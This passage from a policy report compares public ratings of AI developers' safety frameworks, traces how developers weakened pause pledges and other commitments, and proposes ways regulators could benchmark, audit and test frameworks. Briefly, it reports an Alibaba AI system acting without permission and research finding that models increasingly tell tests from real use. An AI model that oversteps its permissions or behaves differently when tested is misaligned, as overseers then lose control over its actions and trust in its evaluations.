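The ceiling probably exaggerates what is feasible. Taking the highest of 12 scores on each criterion tends to select scores that were graded too generously. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score also belongs to a developer outside the five with the most capable models at the time (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Such a developer can promise a lot at little risk if it doesn't expect to build a model dangerous enough that it would have to keep the promise.

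### Have the grades improved?

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares developers over a longer period, as the Summer 2026 index is its fourth edition. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public evidence and companies' answers to a survey. Each company's overall grade is the average of its grades in the six areas. The table includes two of these areas, safety frameworks and current harms.

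| Company | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, Summer 2026 | Current harms, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− | D− |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | C− |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

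Of the eight companies graded in both editions, one company's grade rose, four fell and three stayed the same. This comparison excludes Mistral, which was newly added and would lower an average of all the grades.

Some of the declines may be tiny. OpenAI scored 2.28 on a scale where a C+ starts at 2.3, so it missed its previous grade by 0.02 points, though it is still listed as a C+ in one passage of the index. xAI missed a D− by 0.05 points.

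The index also changed slightly. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two on current harms, covering serious incidents and military use. If these lowered a company's grade for current harms by one full letter, its overall score would fall by about 0.17 points. That alone could explain OpenAI's decline. Nobody can recalculate the grades without the new indicators, because each panel member decides how much weight to give each indicator. A new member also joined the panel, and xAI did not return the survey, though it had for the previous edition.

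Meta made the clearest improvement in the index, rising from sixth place to fourth. This was partly because xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but Meta's own grade also rose, and it had published a much fuller framework in April 2026.

In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Stanford University researchers score how much developers disclose about their models. These scores are also hard to compare across years because the companies and questions change. The average score rose in 2024, then fell 17 points to 41 out of 100 in 2025. Low-scoring newcomers or harder questions could have caused this fall even if no company became more secretive.

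### What developers changed

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared the frameworks themselves rather than their grades. He collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and any explanations the developers had published for their revisions. He then traced individual commitments through 12 revisions by seven developers. He counted a change as material if it altered, for instance, what a commitment covered, what would trigger it, or how firmly it bound the developer.

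Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. One example is a change to the danger threshold in Google DeepMind's framework for models that speed up AI research. An earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of a substantial acceleration. The next version dropped the number, while the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

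The 75 percent figure excludes 173 new commitments. When they are included, the share of material changes that weakened, removed or relocated commitments falls to about 48 percent. Many developers loosened old commitments while adding new ones, as Anthropic did in its largest revision. Meta's 2026 revision was more clearly an expansion, with 57 new commitments and only 11 weakened or removed.

A count like this gives every change equal weight, so dropping a promise to halt development counts the same as dropping one item from a list of tests. Some of the commitments that developers weakened may also have been bad ideas.

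Zhu also found that developers' own accounts of their revisions did not fully identify what had changed, and in which direction, for 64 percent of material changes. The accounts omitted 30 percent of the changes entirely and described another 34 percent only in general terms, such as by saying that procedures had changed. Developers failed to fully announce 70 percent of weakened commitments, compared with 52 percent of strengthened ones.

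The 64 percent figure covers eight revisions. It excludes four by xAI, which published no explanation for any of them, and five by Anthropic, which published marked-up copies showing every edit. Including xAI's revisions would make developers look less open, while including Anthropic's would have the opposite effect.

The study's main weakness is that no second person independently checked the coding. Zhu wrote the rules and settled disputed cases, while language models helped with the first pass and did the repeat coding. The models were versions of Claude, so they were used to assess their own developer, Anthropic. On a sample of 50 items, codes from two other Claude models largely matched the final codes on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction.

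They agreed less on whether the developer had announced the change. They scored about 0.6 on a statistic that, like kappa, corrects for chance. This is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions, so the finding that developers mostly weakened existing commitments is more reliable than the 64 percent figure. That figure also falls to 49 percent if Zhu counts whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments.

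Unannounced revisions can mislead raters too. The Future of Life Institute's panel graded the framework that xAI published in August 2025, but Zhu found a newer version from December, in which xAI had strengthened three commitments, added five and weakened one. The panel may therefore have judged xAI on a slightly weaker framework than the one in force.

### Pledges to pause

The most important commitments that developers have weakened are their pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach a danger limit. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned these pledges. Anthropic removed its pledge in February 2026, in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Several frameworks also make a developer's precautions depend partly on what its rivals do.

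| Developer | How rivals affect its commitments |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | May justify going ahead partly by comparing its models and safeguards with those of rivals. Its board and a separate oversight trust must approve if this plays a major role |
| OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards in light of what others have released, if this does not raise the overall risk of severe harm, it acknowledges the change publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than others' |
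| Google DeepMind | Since 2025, may consider how much risk its model adds to the risk from competitors' models |
| Meta | One test for its highest risk level is whether releasing a model would uniquely make a catastrophic scenario possible |

Meta's clause also depends on rivals, though less obviously than the other clauses do. If a competitor's model already makes the scenario possible, Meta's model does not uniquely enable it.

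The argument for such clauses is that one developer holding back alone does little for safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that fixed thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's lengthy explanation of its 2026 change with unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It hopes to promote the industry-wide measures through research, advocacy and its own example.

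In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute notes that all three attached heavy conditions. Several well-funded companies in different countries, including the US and China, would have to stop at the same time and on terms others could verify.

These positions fit the earlier example of two firms on a shared network, where each does best by spending on security only if its rival does too. They would also suit a company that never wanted to pause, since it would not have to act on a promise whose conditions are never met. Readers cannot tell from the frameworks alone which description is right.

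Measuring risk against rivals can also let total risk grow in small steps. If each new model is allowed to add 5 percent to the risk from existing models, ten models could raise the total by 63 percent. OpenAI's conditions would limit this problem if applied strictly, because the company could not increase overall risk or become less careful than its rivals. But OpenAI itself would judge whether it met those conditions, and it may know little about rivals' unpublished safeguards.

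Under such clauses, ratings could even weaken safeguards, because a company's low score might give its rivals a reason to relax theirs.

The rating penalty for abandoning a pledge has been mild. One panel member wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but Anthropic kept its C+ and received the highest grade of any company for its framework. It had made other commitments that the panel liked, such as outside reviews of its risk reports, and the rest of the field was weaker. Even so, other developers would have little reason to conclude that abandoning a pledge ruins a rating.

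### The OECD's reporting framework

Under the Hiroshima Process, the G7's initiative on advanced AI, developers can voluntarily describe how they manage risk. The OECD published a comparison of their answers in September 2025, which is the nearest thing to an official survey of the sector. The Future of Life Institute describes it as one of the first comparisons of companies' risk management grounded in public policy.

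The exercise is more like APRA's climate survey than the *AI Safety Index*, because the companies describe themselves and no outside panel grades them. Like the survey, it is therefore open to selection bias and generous self-assessment.

One report cannot show whether any developer improved. The Future of Life Institute counts taking part in its index as a sign of openness, which gives developers a small reason to answer its questions.

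### Did a rating cause any of the improvements?

Stelling and colleagues expect public ratings to encourage improvement, especially where a company's reputation affects its hiring or its relations with regulators. They base this on earlier research and did not design their own study to test it. Zhu and the Future of Life Institute also did not set out to establish why companies revised their frameworks, but the timing and content of the revisions provide some clues.

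Meta is the most promising case. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues gave it zero on the criterion of having an executive risk officer. Meta's framework of April 2026 gives its Chief AI Officer overall responsibility for assessing and reducing risk, supported by a Director of Alignment and Risk. It also commits Meta to protecting employees who report violations. But California and the European Union had begun to expect developers to document their governance, and Meta had changed its AI leadership. Either could explain the revision without the ratings. The new framework still describes no internal or external audit of Meta's risk management, a gap the raters had identified.

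Google DeepMind's revision that month looks similar. Zhu found ten strengthened commitments and six weakened ones, a clear improvement on the company's previous revision. But the Future of Life Institute found no audit function in the new version and no executive clearly in charge of risk. Stelling and colleagues had listed both gaps as weaknesses. OpenAI did not revise its framework between April 2025 and June 2026, the cutoff for the index's evidence.

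Raters can also mistake an old promise for a new one. In its grading sheet, the Future of Life Institute calls Anthropic's plan for a roughly annual outside review a positive change. Stelling and colleagues had already found almost the same commitment in the May 2025 version of the policy.

There is more direct evidence that a rating organisation can influence a framework in the case of G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which then came third in SaferAI's rating, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. G42 scored highest for its management risk committee and for external audit. This suggests that practical help can change what a company writes down. But SaferAI was partly marking its own advice, which would naturally include much of what it looks for.

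The *AI Safety Index* has also prompted some companies to disclose more. Google DeepMind and Meta shared details of their whistleblowing policies through the Institute's survey. Such disclosure does not by itself change how a company manages risk.

A stricter test would use the 780 suggestions that Stelling and colleagues published. Researchers could set aside those that a new law or code also requires, then see how many of the rest developers adopted in their next revision. If developers mostly made the required changes and ignored the others, ratings probably added little. Sending the suggestions privately to randomly chosen developers before publishing them would be an even better test, but there are too few developers for a reliable result.

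### Do companies with better grades behave better?

A rating is useful only if it provides some information about a developer's conduct. In the *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the three highest grades for both their frameworks and current harms. This pattern does not hold among the lower-graded companies. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published frameworks, yet they received better grades for current harms than Meta and xAI, which have.

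Incidents reported by June 2026 contributed to this result. The panel marked xAI down after reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexualised images of others, including children. It criticised Meta over children's safety. Lawsuits by families who blame chatbots for deaths counted against OpenAI and Google. The panel thought Alibaba had responded properly after one of its systems acted without permission.

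This is a poor test of safety frameworks because most of these harms are not the severe risks that frameworks cover. The Alibaba incident comes closest, but Alibaba has no framework to judge. The grades for current harms also combine incidents with laboratory tests of the models, and the incidents are not adjusted for how many people use each product. Some panel members may have graded both areas, and a good overall opinion of a company could have raised both of its grades.

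The panel found a clearer gap between documents and behaviour in whistleblowing. It considered Meta's written policy reasonable, but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. It saw similar inconsistencies at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud. In another example, OpenAI received credit for its work with outside testers, but it told the Future of Life Institute that some of this testing finished only after its staff had been using the model widely. Testing that finishes this late cannot protect against dangers that arise during that earlier use inside the company.

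Incidents that became public after 3 June 2026, when the Institute stopped collecting evidence, are a fairer test because they could not have influenced the grades. Researchers would still have to allow for how capable and widely used each company's models are. Anthropic received the highest grade for sharing information, so a simple count of disclosed incidents could make it look more dangerous than a company that disclosed fewer of its incidents.

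## How could a regulator benchmark AI developers' safety frameworks?

The European Union's AI Office and New York State are best placed to benchmark safety frameworks because both can obtain evidence developers keep private. As of December 2026, neither appears to have published a comparison. Some laws now require developers to publish a framework, but a benchmark could still be voluntary if developers were free to withhold extra evidence and a low score alone carried no penalty.

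### Who has the power to do it?

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and request corrections (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). A developer can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must give the Office a safety framework that meets set criteria, along with every update, so the Office could score the frameworks against those criteria.

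The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that developers whose models pose systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, had to answer extra questions. If the Office asked several developers the same questions, it may already have information it could use to compare them.

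California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also creates a dedicated office, DIGIT, within the state's financial regulator. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will work with DIGIT to review developers' frameworks.

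New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires DIGIT to publish an annual report from 2028. The report must include anonymised information about incidents and anything else DIGIT considers relevant to the safety of advanced models, which leaves room for a range-of-practice report. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that New York and California require identical frameworks, so one set of criteria could serve both states. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

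Illinois will require independent compliance audits from the start of 2027. Auditors who check whether a company keeps its promises may not assess whether those promises are as good as its rivals', but their findings would help validate a benchmark.

The state laws may not stay in force. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a presidential order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. If a court struck down the New York law, DIGIT would lose access to confidential information, but anyone could still score the frameworks that developers publish.

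Britain's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models but do not regulate developers. The British institute has described common elements of developers' safety frameworks without scoring them. Developers might be more open with a body that cannot fine them, but they can also refuse its requests.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary too, and it has no enforcement mechanism. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers: internal controls on models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the team and hire the auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers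 of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to have their board committees meet by then. The announced terms do not appear to include comparing the companies or publishing the auditors' findings.

### Choose the criteria

A regulator could start with the ten subjects that the RAISE Act requires a framework to cover, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security and the risks of using a model inside the company. Developers already have to address these, so they could hardly call the criteria arbitrary. But the law requires developers to describe how they handle each subject and doesn't set a standard for how well they must handle it, so a developer that clearly describes a dangerously high threshold may comply.

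A detailed standard, such as the 65 criteria in the SaferAI rating, would give developers more specific feedback. But some criteria borrowed from older industries may not suit AI.

The regulator could instead describe developers' choices without scoring them. Martino Lena points out that the AI Office enforces rules whose key terms developers partly define. Developers decide what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive, and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would show these choices without prescribing them. For example, one developer might stop testing after two weeks without a worrying result, while another might wait until outside experts had tried and failed to find one. Readers could compare the two rules even if nobody yet knew which was better.

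Scoring and description work best together. A regulator could score governance, where other industries have settled practices, and describe the other areas until there is better evidence. Every developer in the SaferAI rating scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, so a score there would mainly confirm that all of them are weak. A description could help researchers find out why. The regulator should report each area separately, since a total score would depend on disputed weights.

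### Gather the evidence

A regulator can easily collect published frameworks without developers' cooperation, but these show only what developers have decided to disclose. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. They propose that independent experts verify developers' claims using secure access to private information.

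Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see evidence including the inner workings of models, training processes, governance records, interviews with staff, and how the company divides its computing power. If a company promises in its framework that a committee can delay a release, auditors could check the minutes to see whether the committee ever has. If the company says safety research is a priority, they could check whether its safety researchers get the computing power they need. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the company as a whole, because a model can cause harm before its release.

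A regulator can legally require developers to provide such evidence or ask them to volunteer it. A legal demand is harder to refuse, and in the EU a misleading answer can lead to a fine. But the AI Office can demand only what it needs to judge whether a developer complies with the Act, and it must state the purpose and legal basis, so it could not freely use this power to study good practice. A voluntary questionnaire could cover more topics, though developers would probably leave out embarrassing details.

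Developers would have particular reason for caution in New York. Every three months, they must normally send DIGIT a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. DIGIT must consider passing these summaries to the state's Attorney General, who announced a unit for AI enforcement in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act exempts the summaries from public records requests, but answers to a voluntary questionnaire might need separate protection.

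The Binghamton centre could collect the extra evidence under a published rule about what it passes on. It might give DIGIT its scores but withhold the interview notes unless it found an immediate danger or a deliberate lie. Developers could let the centre's staff read the most sensitive documents on company premises, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, so that no copies leave the building.

### Validate the answers

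Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, which indicate how far an audit can be trusted. They recommend the lowest as a baseline for all frontier developers. It matches the best current practice in AI and relies heavily on what the company says. At the next level, which they want the most advanced developers to reach soon, auditors see more private information and examine risks across the whole company. Auditors could rule out significant deception at the highest level, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Until they are, even a validated score will depend partly on the developer's honesty.

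A regulator with limited staff has to choose between checking every answer lightly and checking a few thoroughly. Its staff can manage thorough checks if they investigate only a random sample. Suppose a developer exaggerates 12 of its 65 answers and the regulator investigates ten at random. If an investigation always exposes an exaggeration, the regulator has about an 89 percent chance of finding at least one. Checking ten answers at each of 12 developers takes 120 investigations instead of 780. The regulator should tell developers that it will check some answers, but not which ones.

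Test results need special care. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a developer can report a reassuring result in good faith and still be wrong. An assessor should therefore ask both what the test found and how the developer tried to rule out this kind of error.

The regulator could also rely on private auditors, which would save staff time and bring in expertise. But an auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to please that company. To reduce this problem, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving to or from jobs at AI companies. They also want a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

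### Return the results

Removing names from a table does not make it anonymous when there are only about a dozen developers. Four yes-or-no answers allow 16 combinations, which is more than the number of developers, so four answers could be enough to identify a company's row. Anyone who already knew those four facts about the company could then read the rest of its answers.

Publishing each criterion separately would help keep developers anonymous, because readers could not link one answer to the next. The regulator could also withhold any result where fewer than three developers gave the same answer. Otherwise, if it reported that 11 of 12 developers have an internal auditor, readers might guess which one does not. Changes between rounds can also reveal answers. If five of 12 developers have a practice one year, and the count rises to six after a thirteenth joins, the newcomer must have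 it unless another developer's answer has changed.

Anonymizing results makes sense only for private information, so a regulator that benchmarks published frameworks might as well name the developers. Among the 12 frameworks in the SaferAI rating, only Anthropic's describes an executive risk officer in any detail, so readers could identify Anthropic from a high score on that criterion even if its name were withheld.

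| How the regulator returns scores | Main advantage | Main danger | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privately | Developers can be frank | Managers may ignore the results | Confidential evidence and security weaknesses |
| Publicly, with names | Customers, investors and staff can put pressure on developers | Developers may withhold evidence or polish their documents | Published frameworks |
| Privately first, publicly later | Developers have time to fix problems and a deadline for doing so | Developers may rewrite documents without changing their work | Gaps that a company can close within months |

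The American spam trial suggests that private feedback alone may be too weak. Nuclear operators seem to respond to private grades because their peers press them to improve, but AI developers might not put the same pressure on a weak rival.

Delaying publication is a reasonable compromise for findings about governance. The regulator could tell a company in January that the company has no internal audit of risk management, check again in July and publish what it finds then. It should announce this schedule before it collects any evidence, because a developer that answered frankly after being promised secrecy would be unlikely to do so again if the regulator published the findings. It should never publish details of how someone could steal a model.

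Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar division for audits. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report, while the public would see a summary or redacted version. Companies could correct factual errors but not negotiate the conclusions.

### Set a date for the next round

An annual benchmarking round would suit New York, where large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. It would also give staff time to change more than the wording of a document. But Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, and extra reviews after a major release or serious incident.

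Extra reviews make comparison harder, because one developer's score might date from March and another's from October. The regulator can avoid this by scoring every developer on the same date each year and treating the other reviews as updates.

A regulator also needs to know how frameworks have changed since the last round. California and New York require developers to publish a revised framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Zhu criticizes this duty because a justification explains why a framework changed but may not list what changed, and he proposes that developers list every altered commitment. A regulator could ask for such a list before the law requires one.

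The regulator should also keep its own copies of the frameworks. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer changed the text of a file but kept the same web address or version label. A regulator that relied on version labels could compare the wrong documents.

### Decide what a persistent gap triggers

A low score is not in itself a breach of the law, but California punishes developers for breaking the promises in their frameworks, and New York will do the same. This makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. A promise of two weeks of outside testing before every release is much easier to break than a statement that the company "may consult experts as appropriate." A benchmark could partly correct the incentive to be vague by giving vague promises few points.

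The regulator could encourage frank answers without letting developers ignore the results by tying consequences to how long a gap lasts:

| Stage | What the regulator does |
|---|---|
| First round | Tells the developer privately what is missing and asks for a plan |
| Gap remains in the second round | Asks the board for a written explanation and publishes the gap, unless that would help attackers |
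| Gap remains in the third round | Uses its legal powers where the gap may breach a duty, or proposes a new rule where it does not |
| At any time | Acts at once on false statements or an immediate danger |

Regulators' last resort differs by jurisdiction. The AI Office could demand documents, evaluate a model and then request corrections. In New York, the financial regulator could consider further reporting or publication requirements, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and DIGIT could recommend changes to the law in its annual report. Fines in New York can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for a company just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is about 0.6 percent of annual revenue, so publicity or an order to change might matter more.

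Some developers will decline to take part. The regulator could still score their published frameworks and mark the other criteria "no evidence provided". A zero would be misleading, since a developer that refuses to answer may still have good safeguards.

### How could anyone tell whether it worked?

Twelve developers are too few for an ordinary trial in which only half receive feedback, because one unusual company could determine the result. The regulator could instead randomise which criteria each developer gets feedback on. The following numbers are only an illustration.

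Assessors score 12 developers on 65 criteria, which gives 780 scores. For each criterion, the regulator tells six randomly chosen developers how they did and what would improve their score. The other six get no feedback on that criterion. Each developer receives feedback on about half the criteria, so its change in score on those can be compared with its change on the rest. A year later, assessors who do not know which feedback each developer received score every developer on every criterion again.

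Suppose 78 of the 390 scores with feedback (20 percent) have risen, compared with 47 of the 390 without it (12 percent). Feedback seems to have added eight percentage points. If all the scores were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about three to 13 points. But a company that rewrites its chapter on governance may change ten scores at once. If the 780 scores contain only as much information as 260 independent ones, the interval widens to between −1 and 17 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

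Spillovers would also distort the estimate. A manager who learns that the company lacks a risk committee may notice that it also lacks an internal auditor, and a developer may copy an improvement that feedback prompted at a rival. Both would raise scores that the regulator gave no feedback on, making the feedback look less useful than it is. If only 8 percent of scores would have risen without the programme, the true effect in the example would be 12 percentage points instead of 8.

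The bias could also go in the opposite direction if staff neglected other work to fix the gaps the regulator had mentioned. If 16 percent of scores would have risen without the programme, the true effect would be only four percentage points. The regulator could look for spillovers between companies by withholding feedback on a few randomly chosen criteria from all developers. Spillovers within a company would be harder to detect.

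SaferAI has already published suggestions for all 780 scores, so a trial using its criteria could measure only what a regulator's feedback adds to those suggestions. The regulator would also need to exclude urgent dangers from the trial, because it could not responsibly withhold feedback about them for a year. A trial based on frameworks would measure only whether the documents improved. To find out whether practice had changed, assessors would have to check private evidence for a random sample of criteria, including some with feedback and some without.

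### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that regulators have the expertise to do this. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the AI Office has about 125 staff, and that a lead negotiator of the AI Act considers this far too few. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that only 36 work in its evaluation unit. The EU also waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after the US imposed export controls.

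Reading frameworks takes fewer people than testing models. If two assessors each spent two hours on every one of the 780 scores, that would take 3,120 hours, or about a year's work for two people. Financial supervisors already know how to judge a risk committee or an internal audit. New York can charge developers for the cost of its office, and the Binghamton centre has $55 million in donations and capital. A lack of expertise is a much stronger objection to validation, because assessors who cannot tell whether a safeguard works will have to trust the developer or hire someone who can.

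A public score may also give false assurance. Customers might take 80 percent to mean that a model is safe, when it means only that the company meets 80 percent of a standard that may omit the most serious danger. Publishing the level of assurance and an expiry date beside each score would help careful readers, but headlines probably won't include either. Regulators therefore have good reason to avoid a single overall score and to say plainly which risks nobody yet knows how to assess.

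Developers will also tailor their frameworks to the criteria if a few new sentences can raise their scores. The regulator can discourage this by publishing the criteria and checking a random sample of claims. A developer that doesn't know which claims the regulator will check has a reason to make all of them true. This is better than keeping the criteria secret, which would make tailoring harder but stop developers from learning what good practice is. The regulator can also give most of the credit for evidence that a practice is in use, such as a record of a release that safety staff delayed.

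The most political objection is that a voluntary scheme will delay binding rules. The White House accord gives critics some support. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as part of a light regulatory approach that the president called "self-policing", and his administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation. Lawmakers who want to avoid a fight could treat respectable scores as a reason to wait.

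The objection is weaker in the EU, California and New York, which already have binding rules. A benchmark could help regulators there make the rules more specific by showing which practices are feasible and which ones developers still avoid. New York's legislators removed a requirement for outside audits from the RAISE Act before passing it. If a benchmark showed that developers with outside auditors made more accurate claims, the case for restoring that requirement would be stronger.

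A regulator that intends to propose binding rules should say when it will do so and what benchmarking result would lead it not to. For example, it could announce that it will propose requiring internal audits if fewer than nine of the 12 developers have them after two rounds of benchmarking. It might still back down, as APRA seems to have done with its climate standard, but developers and the public would see that it had.
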